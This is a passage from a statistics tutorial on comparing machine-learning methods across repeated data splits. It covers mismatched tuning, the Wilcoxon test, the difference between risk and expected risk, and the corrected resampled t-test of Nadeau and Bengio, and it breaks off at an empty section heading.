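Per-split results do not give a fair comparison if the two methods ran under different conditions. Suppose the difference on split k is d_k = δ + b + e_k, where δ is the true difference under equal conditions, b is the effect of the unequal conditions, and e_k is noise that changes from split to split. The t-test checks whether δ + b is zero. Adding splits averages out e_k but does not change b, so with enough splits even a small bias becomes significant. The differences alone are not enough to separate b from δ.

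Mukhoti and colleagues found a bias of this kind in the literature on Bayesian neural networks. One case was the variational matrix Gaussian (VMG), which describes the uncertainty in a network's weights with distributions over whole matrices. Its developers trained it until it stopped improving but compared it with dropout results from much shorter runs. A later paper introduced PBP-MV, a variant of PBP, and compared it only with VMG. Mukhoti and colleagues retrained dropout for 4,000 passes, first with settings chosen as in the original dropout paper and then with a grid search for the dropout rate and the assumed noise level. They scored the grid search candidates on a fifth of the training data. The table shows RMSE with standard errors.

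| Dataset | Dropout, short training | Dropout, 4,000 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 ± 0.19 | 2.83 ± 0.17 | 2.90 ± 0.18 | 2.70 ± 0.13 | 3.11 ± 0.15 |
| Concrete | 5.23 ± 0.12 | 4.93 ± 0.14 | 4.82 ± 0.16 | 4.89 ± 0.12 | 5.08 ± 0.14 |
| Energy | 1.66 ± 0.04 | 1.08 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |
| Protein | 4.36 ± 0.01 | 4.27 ± 0.01 | 4.27 ± 0.02 | 4.13 ± 0.02 | 3.94 ± 0.02 |
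| Yacht | 1.11 ± 0.09 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

On energy, VMG beats the old dropout figure by 1.12. Even if the two methods' results were uncorrelated, t would be about 25, and pairing would probably make it larger. Training dropout for longer with better settings removes the entire difference. On yacht, these changes reverse the order, taking dropout from 1.11 to 0.67, compared with 0.71 for VMG.

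Mukhoti and his co-authors conclude that dropout outperforms VMG and two other methods when trained under the same conditions, and comes a close second to PBP-MV. Their results support a weaker claim about VMG. Across the nine datasets, tuned dropout has the lower RMSE on four, VMG has the lower RMSE on two (Boston and protein), and they tie on three to the printed precision. Dropout has the better log likelihood on seven of the nine. The results for the other methods also come from those methods' own papers, so their tuning may still differ from dropout's, and there are no per-split results for testing small gaps such as 0.07 on concrete. The experiment does show that the old comparison greatly overstated VMG's advantage over dropout.

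Preprocessing should also match. Both methods should get the same inputs and the same rescaling, computed from the training part alone. If one pipeline fills in missing values using the whole dataset, or predicts the logarithm of a skewed target while the other predicts the target itself, that difference will affect the comparison on every split. A researcher who wants to study such a step should name it in the paper as part of the method.

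Tuning is harder to match. Eve and colleagues treat the search for settings as part of the learning algorithm, which is legitimate as long as the search uses only training data. A fair comparison then gives both algorithms a similar search budget on every split. An obvious rule is to give both the same number of trials, although 30 trials cover two settings much more densely than they cover six settings. Tuning that authors do by hand on their own method before the experiment also counts, but papers rarely report it. Bouthillier and colleagues cite studies of recommender systems and of metric learning (learning to measure similarity) in which controlling such factors changed the conclusions. Mukhoti and his co-authors cite a case from language modelling in which, once all models were properly tuned, a standard network did as well as the models from several years of supposed progress.

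The measure used to choose settings also matters. Ober and Rasmussen used log likelihood on validation data. On the concrete dataset, their plain two-layer network had an RMSE of 5.13 with settings chosen this way and 4.79 with untuned defaults, almost the same as the 4.78 of their best tuned model. A test on the tuned results could have found a significant difference in RMSE that came largely from tuning for log likelihood instead of RMSE.

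How to match training length depends on the claim. Hernández-Lobato and Adams fixed the number of passes and also compared running times, which suits a claim about what a method achieves quickly. A claim about the best accuracy a method can reach requires training each method until it stops improving, even if one needs ten times as many passes as the other. Either comparison is fair as long as the two are not mixed.

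A mismatch can also arise after training. Williams used data on mouse behaviour to compare two classifiers by the log probability they gave the correct label. Logistic regression beat a support vector machine with t = 7.06 and p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. But the raw outputs of support vector machines are known to be poor probabilities, and the tiny p-value mostly reflected a missing calibration step. After Williams applied a standard rescaling to the outputs of all the classifiers, the data no longer showed whether the two differed by an amount that matters in practice.

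### Skewed differences and the Wilcoxon test

The t-test can also mislead when a few differences are much larger than the rest. Suppose that over 20 splits A leads B by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a t of 4.5 in A's favour. If B then fails badly on one split, so that A leads there by 3.0 instead of 0.1, A's average lead grows to 0.245, but t falls to 1.7 and the result is no longer significant. The outlier raises the standard deviation far more than the mean. Small regression benchmarks can easily produce such outliers, since a single badly missed case can dominate the score.

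Williams recommends checking the differences with a quantile-quantile plot, which plots the sorted differences against the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal data lie close to a straight line, while outliers fall away from it at the ends. In his mouse data, the median difference was 0.51 but the mean was only 0.34, because the support vector machine did much better on a few observations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly notes that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks or from a few large reversals, so the mean alone does not describe how two systems differ.

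A common alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to K for the largest. It then adds up the ranks separately for the splits that A won and those that B won. If the differences are symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to belong to a win for A or for B, so very unequal sums are improbable. An outlier counts for at most rank K, however extreme it is. In the example with B's failure, the test would treat a lead of 3.0 the same as a lead of 0.5, as long as either would be the largest of the 20 differences.

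This protection means losing information about the size of the differences. *Refnd* (2026) compared ways of splitting relational data over 10 random seeds and chose the Wilcoxon test because 10 values are too few to check for normality. The ordering was the same for every seed, so every comparison produced the smallest p-value possible with 10 pairs, 2/2¹⁰ or about 0.002, even though the mean differences ranged from 0.049 to 0.176.

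Sources disagree about when the Wilcoxon test applies. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) suggests it for differences that may not be normal or even symmetric, while Williams lists symmetry among its assumptions. Both have a point, because the answer depends on the hypothesis. The test remains valid for checking whether the differences are symmetric around zero. If they are skewed, however, a significant result does not show that their mean differs from zero, and the test can favour the model with the higher average error. Suppose A's error is lower than B's by close to 0.1 on 19 splits and higher by 3.0 on the twentieth. B then has the lower average error, by 0.055, and the t-test finds no significant difference (p = 0.73). The Wilcoxon test favours A (p = 0.0007), because B's single win contributes only 20 to the total rank sum of 210. The Wilcoxon test also assumes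 independent differences, so switching to it does not solve the problem of cases being reused between splits.

### The better average and the larger number of wins

This conflict between the average and the typical split occurs in practice. When Eve and colleagues trained language models on 3,000 Yelp reviews to predict star ratings, XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher than BERT, but its failed training runs pulled its average below BERT's. In each of 50 repetitions, they scored 20 trained models of each kind on 600,000 further reviews. BERT's mean accuracy was 0.0056 higher, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.0185 across repetitions. The paired t-test gives t = 0.0056 / (0.0185/√50) = 2.15 and p = 0.037, a significant result in favour of BERT.

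Counting wins leads to the opposite conclusion. On a single split, BERT was ahead in only 12 of the 50 repetitions. If ties count as wins for XLM-RoBERTa, the score is 38 to 12, and 50 tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided with probability of about 0.0003. Both results are significant, and both can be correct because BERT has the better mean while XLM-RoBERTa is more likely to win a single comparison.

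The two measures sometimes agree. With 1,000 training reviews, BERT's mean lead was 0.029 and it won 68% of the individual splits. With 3,000 reviews, its mean lead was a fifth as large, and XLM-RoBERTa's failures were enough to determine the sign of the mean difference.

Bouthillier and his co-authors propose judging a new algorithm by the probability that it beats the old one in a single run, as well as by its average performance. A win count estimates this probability directly. This measure suits someone who will train one model, check it on held-out data and retrain it if it fails. On the Yelp data, that person should prefer XLM-RoBERTa. Someone who has to train many models automatically and cannot check each one would end up using the failed models too, and would do better with BERT.

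## What a significant difference is a claim about

Suppose a paired t-test on 20 splits of the yacht data gives p = 0.01 in favour of method A. This result supports a claim about the average difference between the methods over all possible splits of the 308 yacht cases. The researcher may instead conclude that A's trained network is better than B's, that A is the better way to train networks on data of this kind, or that A is the better method in general. These three conclusions are all broader than what the test supports, and each needs different evidence.

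### Predictors, learning algorithms and tasks

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine types, according to whether the researcher studies one task or several, evaluates predictors or learning algorithms, and has plenty of data or little. The maker of an instrument that classifies blood cells evaluates predictors, because it sells one trained predictor and wants the most accurate one. The maker of an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail evaluates learning algorithms, because it sells an algorithm that will train on messages the company never sees. Williams keeps three comparisons from this scheme: two predictors on one task, two learning algorithms on one task, and two learning algorithms across many tasks.

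On a single task, the two comparisons involve different averages, which Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, call risk and expected risk. The risk of a predictor g is its true error, the average loss L on new cases (x, y) from the same source as the data:

R(g) = E[ L(y, g(x)) ].

For squared error, L is (y − g(x))². The expected risk of a learning algorithm A is the average risk of the predictors it produces, over all training sets T of n_tr cases from that source (and over random seeds, if the algorithm uses them):

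expected risk of A = E_T[ R(A(T)) ].

Suppose there are three equally likely training sets. A turns them into predictors with risks of 8, 9 and 13, while B's predictors always have a risk of 9.5. A's expected risk is 10, so B is the better algorithm, but A gives the better predictor on two of the three training sets. (RMSE is the root of an average, so a table of RMSEs estimates a slightly different quantity, the mean RMSE for training and test sets of the sizes used. The distinction between predictors and algorithms is the same.)

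Researchers who publish new methods usually mean expected risk. *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* (Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues, 2013) contrasts them with a biologist who has one dataset and wants to know which of two predictors trained on it will do better on future cases. With little data, the biologist's question can't be answered directly, because every row is used to train the final predictors and none is left to test them. Dietterich notes that some researchers then answer the question about algorithms instead, and choose the predictor from the algorithm that usually does better. According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, risk and expected risk are often so close that the difference hardly affects a confidence interval, but they can differ greatly for flexible methods such as random forests on data with many inputs.

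Williams borrows a distinction from experimental design that helps separate the possible targets. A factor is fixed if the conclusion concerns the particular values in the experiment, and random if those values are a sample and the conclusion should hold for new ones.

| Target | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in risk | two trained predictors | test cases |
| Within-dataset average | two algorithms, one dataset, the training size | splits and seeds |
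| Difference in expected risk | two algorithms, one source of data, the training size | training sets, test cases and seeds |
| Difference across tasks | two algorithms | tasks, and the data for each |

The within-dataset average does not appear among the questions of Dietterich or Williams, although it is what repeated splitting measures most directly.

### The argument for the plain test

The within-dataset average, written θ(D) for a dataset D, is the mean paired difference over every possible split of D into training and test sets of the chosen sizes. With 308 rows and 31 of them in the test set, there are about 10⁴² splits. That is too many to run, but a random sample of them gives an estimate of θ(D). The case for using the plain t-test on that sample has four steps.

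1. Hold the dataset fixed. Each difference d_k then depends only on the split and on any random seeds.
2. The researcher draws each split independently of the others. Given the dataset, the differences are therefore independent too, and they all have the same mean, θ(D).
3. The average of enough independent draws is approximately normal, and s_d/√K estimates its standard error.
4. The t-test is therefore a roughly valid test of whether θ(D) is zero.

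The overlap between splits doesn't invalidate any of these steps. If a card is put back and the deck reshuffled after each draw, the draws are independent and a fair sample of that deck, even though the same card can come up twice. The third step is the weakest with only 20 splits, because a few very large differences can make the normal approximation poor.

Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues (2005) built a general framework on this kind of reasoning in *The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*. They draw bootstrap samples from the dataset instead of splitting it at random, run every algorithm on each sample and apply standard tests to the results, with no special estimate of the variance. They state that the inference is conditional on the observed dataset.

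Nothing in the four steps concerns new data from the same source. Let Δ be the difference in expected risk between the two algorithms. If the dataset is itself a random draw, the average difference over K splits is

d̄ = Δ + (θ(D) − Δ) + (d̄ − θ(D)).

The last term is the error from running K splits instead of all of them, and it shrinks as K grows. The middle term is the error from drawing this particular dataset, which may contain unusually many cases that suit A. This error is the same for every split, so more splits don't reduce it, and s_d doesn't measure it. The differences can therefore be independent given the dataset but dependent as evidence about expected risk, because a dataset that favours A shifts all K of them in the same direction. Eve and colleagues express the variance that remains, however many splits are run, as the covariance between the results of two splits.

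Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, measured how misleading this kind of luck can be. They treated nine large UCI classification datasets as complete populations and drew samples of 200 and 1,000 rows from each. On each sample, they evaluated a decision tree method and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, using ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. They repeated this up to 30 times with new random divisions. Then they checked whether the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy of the predictor trained on the whole sample, which they measured on the rest of the population. The table shows how many of the 18 intervals contained it.

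| Sample size | One cross-validation | 10 repetitions | 30 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rows | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 rows | 15 | 6 | 5 |

Repetition made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true accuracy. Some of the misses occurred because cross-validation trains on only 90% of the sample, which tends to make a method look slightly worse than it is. That cannot explain the decision tree's result on 200 rows of a chess dataset. After 30 repetitions its interval ran from 96.2% to 97.1%, but the true accuracy was 93.9%. The sample was apparently an easy one, and all 30 repetitions reused it.

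These are accuracies of single methods. Taking a paired difference largely removes the effect of a sample being easy for both methods, but not the effect of it suiting only one of them. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, found that when a researcher averages over splits, intervals based on the normal approximation are valid for many purposes but may contain the true value too rarely when used to compare two models.

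### 308 rows, split 10,000 times

Suppose A and B have exactly the same expected risk when trained on 277 cases from some source of yacht data. A researcher collects 308 rows from that source, splits them 10,000 times and applies the plain t-test. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 across splits of any one dataset, and θ(D) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 across datasets of this size.

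The standard error in the test is 0.10/√10,000 = 0.001. A dataset with θ(D) = 0.03 gives a t of about 30, and one with θ(D) = 0.003 gives a t of about 3. A non-significant result has a good chance of occurring only when θ(D) is within about 0.002 of zero, which is true of only about 5% of datasets. The test therefore gives a significant difference about 95% of the time, favouring A and B equally often. Under the same assumptions, the rate of significant results is about 23% with 20 splits, 53% with 100 and 84% with 1,000.

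These results are all false positives if read as claims about expected risk, but nearly all are correct as claims about the 308 rows. A second researcher who splits the same rows 10,000 times will almost always find the same winner, while one who collects 308 new rows will find the opposite winner about half the time.

The assumption that θ(D) varies between datasets is hard to avoid unless the two algorithms make the same predictions. Dietterich simulated a population with two equally common kinds of case. Algorithm A misclassified 5% of one kind and 15% of the other, and B did the reverse, so both had an overall error rate of 10%. A sample of 308 cases from this population contains exactly 154 of each kind only 4.5% of the time. In every other sample, one algorithm has an apparent advantage. If 163 of the cases are of the kind A classifies better, A's average error rate is 9.7% and B's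 is 10.3%. Using more splits of that sample will only measure the gap more precisely.

Hothorn and colleagues ran a regression simulation in which the effect is milder. They compared a straight line with a quadratic curve on 150 cases, where the true relation was y = 2x + βx² plus noise, with x between 0 and 5. At β = 0.02 the line has the lower expected risk, by the standard formula for least squares, because the curvature is too slight to estimate well from 150 cases. With 250 fresh training sets and a test set of 2,000 cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level favoured the quadratic in 2.9% of 5,000 repetitions. With 250 bootstrap samples of a single dataset, and the left-out cases as test sets, it did so in 11.4%. Since the line is better here, the only error the test can make is to favour the quadratic, and with bootstrap samples it did so at more than twice the nominal rate.

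### When the benchmark itself is the subject

The researcher might reply that the claim was only about the yacht data, since everyone in the field uses the same 308 rows. The plain test suits this claim, because a significant result makes it likely that another laboratory, drawing its own random splits of the same file, will find the same winner. The test is also suitable when the rows are the entire population and the task is to predict some of them from the others. For example, a company might have measured the heating load of a random 90% of its buildings and want estimates for the rest.

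For such a claim, however, significance depends largely on how many splits one has time to run. θ(D) is almost never exactly zero, so with enough splits nearly any pair of methods will differ significantly, and only the size of the difference is informative. Hothorn and colleagues give the same warning about large numbers of bootstrap samples and recommend using confidence intervals to judge whether a difference matters in practice. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel go further, arguing that inference about the average over all splits of one dataset is easy but that this average is of little interest.

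The reply fails once a paper draws conclusions beyond the file. Few readers need predictions for the 308 hull tests in the yacht data, which a laboratory finished long ago. They care about the data as evidence of how a method will do elsewhere, and claiming a better regression method in the abstract encourages that reading. Some authors limit their claims explicitly. *LACS* (2026), for example, proposes a way of choosing which training cases to skip, includes comparisons on 14 datasets, and states that it makes no probabilistic claim that they are a random sample of all tasks.

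Boulesteix and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no widely accepted test existed for differences in expected risk on a single real dataset. Such a test requires an estimate of the variance between datasets, but the researcher has only one dataset. *Look before you leap* (2015) advises researchers to state clearly what they are trying to estimate, and suggests that in some cases it may be better to interpret the results directly, without a test.

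### One training size

A claim about expected risk also applies to only one training-set size. With 90/10 splits of the yacht data, that size is 277 cases. Someone who plans to train on all 308, or on 3,000 cases from a later series of tests, has to assume that the methods would rank the same. Dietterich states this assumption as the relative difference between two algorithms changing slowly with the size of the training set. A researcher can check it by repeating the comparison with smaller training sets, but not with the full dataset, because that would leave no cases for testing.

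Learning curves, which plot expected risk against training size, can cross, as they do for the simulated line and quadratic. Apart from noise that no method can predict, the line's mean squared error is about 7.8β² from the curvature it misses plus about 1/n from estimating one coefficient from n cases. The quadratic captures the curvature, but estimating its two coefficients adds about 2/n. With β = 0.03, the error from missed curvature is 0.007. The line is better at n = 50 (0.027 against 0.040), the quadratic is better at n = 500 (0.004 against 0.009), and the curves cross near n = 140. A researcher who tested the two methods on training sets of 50 cases could correctly find that the line is better, but anyone with 500 cases would do better with the quadratic.

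### Rows that are not interchangeable

Random splitting treats the rows as interchangeable, which assumes that future cases will resemble the training data as closely as the test rows do. The yacht data contain measurements of 22 hull forms at 14 speeds each. A random test set of 31 rows will almost never include all 14 rows for one hull, so a method almost always trains on some speeds for every hull in the test set. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method fills in missing measurements for known hulls, whereas a yacht designer would probably want predictions for a new hull.

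Gap splits, by contrast, make the test cases differ from the training data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) creates one split for each input by sorting the rows by that input, testing on the middle third and training on the two outer thirds. Concrete has eight inputs, so it has eight gap splits. In one of them, a method trains on mixes with little cement or a lot of it and has to predict the strength of those in between.

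The gap splits tested whether methods become less certain in regions without training data. Random splits hardly test this, because the test rows lie among the training rows. Mean-field variational inference, which approximates the uncertainty in a network's weights by treating them as independent, was among the best methods on the standard splits. But on the gap splits of the energy and naval data, its log likelihood was about as poor as that of a plain network, which failed catastrophically. The linearised Laplace approximation, a technique from the early 1990s, did well on the standard splits and avoided such failures on the gap splits.

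The reversal on concrete in Ober and Rasmussen's results also occurs on other datasets. The neural linear model with the lowest error on random splits of Boston, concrete, power plant and protein had a higher error than seven of its competitors on the gap splits of all four.

| Dataset | Best model on random splits | The same model on gap splits | Seven other models on gap splits |
|---|---|---|---|
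| Boston housing | 2.91 ± 0.19 | 3.87 ± 0.21 | 3.62 to 3.85 |
| Concrete | 4.78 ± 0.19 | 9.20 ± 0.55 | 7.33 to 8.27 |
| Power plant | 3.70 ± 0.04 | 5.27 ± 0.36 | 4.24 to 5.23 |
| Protein | 3.88 ± 0.02 | 5.46 ± 0.17 | 5.13 to 5.37 |

On three of the datasets, the model is only slightly behind the next worst of the seven, and the standard errors are too large to settle their order. It is further behind on concrete. The reversal is much larger in the log likelihoods for the naval data. On random splits, a two-layer neural linear model with a penalty on its weights scored 8.58 ± 0.03, the second best of the ten models, and the plain one-layer network came last with 5.19 ± 0.05. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated, t would be about 58. On the gap splits, however, the plain network averaged −12 and the neural linear model about −12,295.

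Part of the increase in error under gap splits comes from having less data, because they leave only 687 of the 1,030 concrete mixes for training and validation, compared with 927 in a 90/10 split. Gap splits are deliberately harsh, and random splits remain the better guide for someone whose new mixes will be scattered among the old ones. But an engineer who wants to predict a range of mixes that nobody has tested would learn little from random splits, however small the p-value.

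## Overlapping splits and the corrected t-test

To draw conclusions about two learning algorithms that extend beyond one data file, a researcher needs a standard error that accounts for the reuse of cases, which the plain paired t-test does not provide. Researchers in other sciences call this mistake pseudo-replication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same material as separate observations. How much harm it does depends on the correlation between the differences from two splits, which a researcher cannot determine from a single dataset. Dietterich responded by looking for a better experimental design, while Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the random splits and guessed the correlation.

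### What two splits have in common

Each 90/10 split of the Boston data has 455 training cases and 51 test cases. Two independently drawn splits divide the 506 cases roughly as follows.

| | Test case in split 2 | Training case in split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test case in split 1 | 5 | 46 |
| Training case in split 1 | 46 | 409 |

If A predicts one of the five shared test cases far better than B does, both differences move in A's favour. The 409 shared training cases also make the results correlated, because they tend to produce similar predictors. A peculiarity of the data that makes B predict poorly in one split will probably do so in most others.

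Results can be correlated even when the test sets have no cases in common. Dietterich's example is the nearest neighbour algorithm, which gives each new case the class of the most similar training case. Suppose the data consist of a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another, and a researcher splits the data in half, trains on each half and tests on the other. If the whole small cluster falls in one half, the run that trains without it misclassifies all of it, and the other run may misclassify some cases from the large cluster because their nearest neighbours are in the small one. If the small cluster is evenly divided, both runs are more accurate.

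Over 20 splits, the Boston benchmark produces 1,020 test errors per method, but they come from only about 446 different cases. The remaining 60 or so never appear in a test set.

### The variance of a mean of correlated differences

Suppose that each difference d_k has variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the sum of K variances, each equal to σ², and K(K−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

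Var(d̄) = σ² [ 1/K + (K−1)ρ/K ] = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/K.

Running more splits shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ², the variance across datasets of the within-dataset average θ(D).

The plain t-test leaves out ρσ² altogether, and it also underestimates σ². Its s_d measures how far the differences lie from their own mean, so it misses whatever moves all of them together. On average, s_d² equals (1−ρ)σ². Dividing the true variance of d̄ by the average of the test's estimate, s_d²/K, gives

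1 + Kρ/(1−ρ).

Nadeau and Bengio call this the "political ratio", because statisticians call a test liberal if it rejects too often and conservative if it rejects too rarely. The next table shows the consequences for ρ = 0.1, assuming normally distributed differences and a threshold of 0.05.

| Splits | Variance of the mean, as a share of σ² | Independent splits that would be as precise | Type I error of the plain t-test |
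|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.280 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.190 | 5.3 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.109 | 9.2 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 9.9 | 85% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 splits adds less information than one independent split would, but it raises the false positive rate from 57% to 85%.

Nadeau and Bengio show that repeating the whole benchmark does not measure the true variance either. Suppose we run 15 separate sets of 20 splits and measure how much their averages vary. All 15 averages come from the same dataset, so their spread omits the variation between datasets and underestimates the true variance by the same factor as the plain test.

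### Dietterich's comparison of five tests

Dietterich used a simulation to measure how often common tests declare a difference between two equally good classification algorithms. He used the population described earlier, in which A does better on one half of the cases and B on the other, and varied the overall error rate from 10% to 40%. In each of 1,000 repetitions, he drew a dataset of 300 cases and applied five tests at the 5% level.

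| Test | Procedure | Runs per algorithm | Dietterich's finding on Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | One split; compares the number of cases that only A gets wrong with the number that only B gets wrong | 1 | Low |
| Difference of two proportions | One split; treats the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets | 1 | Too high in some situations |
| Plain t-test over random splits | 30 splits, with two thirds of the cases for training | 30 | Very high |
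| t-test over ten-fold cross-validation | Ten folds, each serving once as the test set | 10 | Somewhat too high |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Five random halvings, training on each half and testing on the other | 10 | Acceptable |

The variance formula predicts that the plain t-test in this simulation will have a Type I error rate of about 11% when the algorithms' error rate is 10%, and about 30% when their error rate is 40%. In the first case, the correlation between splits is only about 0.02, but with 30 splits that is enough to double the Type I error rate.

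The simulation decided at random whether each algorithm misclassified a case, using the error rate assigned to that kind of case. Because it trained no algorithms, it could not reproduce every effect of changing the training data, so Dietterich ran a second set of experiments with real algorithms, including the decision tree program C4.5 and nearest neighbour. He distorted the similarity measure that nearest neighbour uses, making it less accurate until it matched C4.5. He left out the plain t-test over random splits, which had already done badly and took the most computation. The t-test over ten-fold cross-validation had done acceptably in the simulation, but it gave too many false alarms with real algorithms. On samples of a letter recognition dataset, Dietterich found a significant correlation between the differences from two folds of the same cross-validation, but no significant correlation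 between those from folds of separate datasets.

Dietterich concluded that the test for the difference of two proportions and the plain t-test over random splits "should never be used". The t-test over ten-fold cross-validation was the most powerful, but it also gave more false positives, which makes its power less of an advantage. Among the tests with acceptable Type I error, the 5×2 test was slightly more powerful than McNemar's. Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that are practical to run only once, and the 5×2 test for those that can run ten times.

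All of this evidence comes from classification. McNemar's test counts right and wrong answers, so it has no direct counterpart for RMSE. The argument against the plain t-test still applies to regression, because the variance formula holds for any measure of error. Nadeau and Bengio later confirmed the problem in simulated regression.

### The 5×2 test and its F version

The 5×2 test begins by dividing the dataset at random into two halves. Both methods train on the first half and predict the second, then train on the second and predict the first. This gives two paired differences, and the researcher repeats the procedure with four more random divisions. Let d_i1 and d_i2 be the differences from division i, and m_i their mean. Then

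s_i² = (d_i1 − m_i)² + (d_i2 − m_i)²

estimates the variance from that division, and the test statistic is

t = d_11 / √[ (s_1² + s_2² + s_3² + s_4² + s_5²) / 5 ].

The researcher compares the test statistic to Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, for which the 0.05 threshold is 2.57. Because each division splits the data in half, its two training sets share no cases, but all five divisions reuse the same data.

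The numerator, unusually, uses only the first of the ten differences. In early experiments, Dietterich found that the average difference over cross-validation folds was sometimes a very poor estimate of the true difference, which caused the false alarms. Replacing the average with a single difference made the statistic behave well. He also chose five divisions empirically. Using fewer raised the Type I error because the variance estimate was noisy, and using more raised it too, probably because of the dependence between divisions.

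In 1999 Ethem Alpaydın pointed out that any of the ten differences could equally well serve as the numerator, and that the verdict can depend on which one happens to come first. His version uses all of them:

F = (sum of the ten squared differences) / [ 2 (s_1² + … + s_5²) ],

which he compared with an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. (An F distribution describes the ratio of two independent variance estimates.) The 0.05 threshold is 4.74.

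Suppose the five divisions give these invented differences in RMSE:

| | Division 1 | Division 2 | Division 3 | Division 4 | Division 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Second half | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| s_i² | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.005 |

The five variances average 0.01, so t = −0.30/0.10 = −3.0, which is significant (p = 0.03). Swapping the labels of the two halves of the first division would change t to −1.0, which is far from significant. Alpaydın's F is 0.45/0.10 = 4.5 with either labelling, just below the threshold for significance.

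Nadeau and Bengio found further faults in Dietterich's t. It does not quite follow the t distribution even if all ten differences are independent, because d_11 appears in both the numerator and s_1². Leaving the first division out of the denominator fixes this but loses one degree of freedom. Both versions also train on half of the data, which is a more serious drawback for small benchmarks. On yacht, the test would compare methods trained on 154 cases, but a 90/10 table reports results for methods trained on 277. If the two learning curves cross between those sizes, the test can correctly favour the method that does worse in the table.

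### Why one dataset cannot settle the variance

The t-test over random splits would be easy to repair if researchers could estimate ρ, the correlation between results from different splits, from the splits themselves. For two fixed predictors, they could estimate the variance directly, because the test cases are independent draws and the spread of the differences between the predictors' errors shows how much the average difference might change with other cases. Comparing learning algorithms is harder because the results also depend on the training data, and splits of one dataset share most of that data.

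If some peculiarity of the 308 yacht cases lowers A's error by the same amount on every test case after every training run, all the differences shift equally and their spread does not change. A true advantage of the same size would produce identical results, so the researcher would need a second dataset from the same source to distinguish the two.

The proof by Nadeau and Bengio uses the same idea. The variance of d̄ depends on three quantities: the variance of the result on a single test case, the covariance of two results in the same test set, and the covariance of two results from different splits. The observed results can be used to estimate the differences between these quantities but not their common level, which also affects the variance of d̄. They therefore conclude that a general estimator of this variance cannot be both unbiased (correct on average) and never negative. Their proof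 covers estimators built from squares and products of the individual results.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved the corresponding result for k-fold cross-validation in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. The test sets within one cross-validation do not overlap, but the training sets do, and the level of the covariance again cannot be recovered from the results. No estimator of the variance can therefore be unbiased for every possible source of data, though the theorem allows one that is accurate for a particular kind of data or usually close. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study that predicts cognitive ability from brain scans, concludes that any test for repeated cross-validation has to trade bias against variance.

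### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

By the formulas above, s_d² estimates (1−ρ)σ², so the correct variance of d̄ is on average

s_d² [ 1/K + ρ/(1−ρ) ].

The only missing number is ρ. To obtain it, Nadeau and Bengio pretend that the result on a test case depends only on that case, not on which training cases the algorithms saw. Each case i then has a fixed difference f_i, the same in every split whose test set includes it. The value of ρ follows in four steps, where n = n_tr + n_te is the size of the dataset and v is the variance of f_i between cases.

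1. The difference on one split is an average of n_te independent values, so its variance is v/n_te.
2. Two random test sets have n_te²/n cases in common on average. Only these cases contribute to the covariance between the two splits, which is (n_te²/n) × v/n_te² = v/n.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance: ρ = (v/n) / (v/n_te) = n_te/(n_te + n_tr).
4. It follows that ρ/(1−ρ) = n_te/n_tr.

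The corrected statistic is therefore

t = d̄ / ( s_d √(1/K + n_te/n_tr) ),

which the researcher compares with the t distribution with K−1 degrees of freedom, as in the plain test. If the approximation holds, the variance with unlimited splits is v/n, exactly that of an average over n independent cases. Splitting the data many times then gives as much information as testing once on every case in the file, and no more.

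The derivation of the correction counts only shared test cases and ignores the effect of the training sets, though papers often describe the correction as an allowance for overlapping training sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, explains the ratio n_te/n_tr this way. Nadeau and Bengio call the approximation of ignoring the training sets "gross", but defend it as better than assuming ρ = 0. They expect it to work for algorithms whose predictions change little from one training set to another, such as a simple parametric model with plenty of data, and to work less well for decision trees and nearest neighbour methods, where a few different training cases can change the predictions considerably.

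The derivation also assumes independent random splits. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial that also presents a Bayesian version of the test, notes that researchers now commonly use the same correction for cross-validation. The correction has even less theoretical support there, because the folds of a single cross-validation share no test cases and step 2 does not apply.

### The correction in numbers

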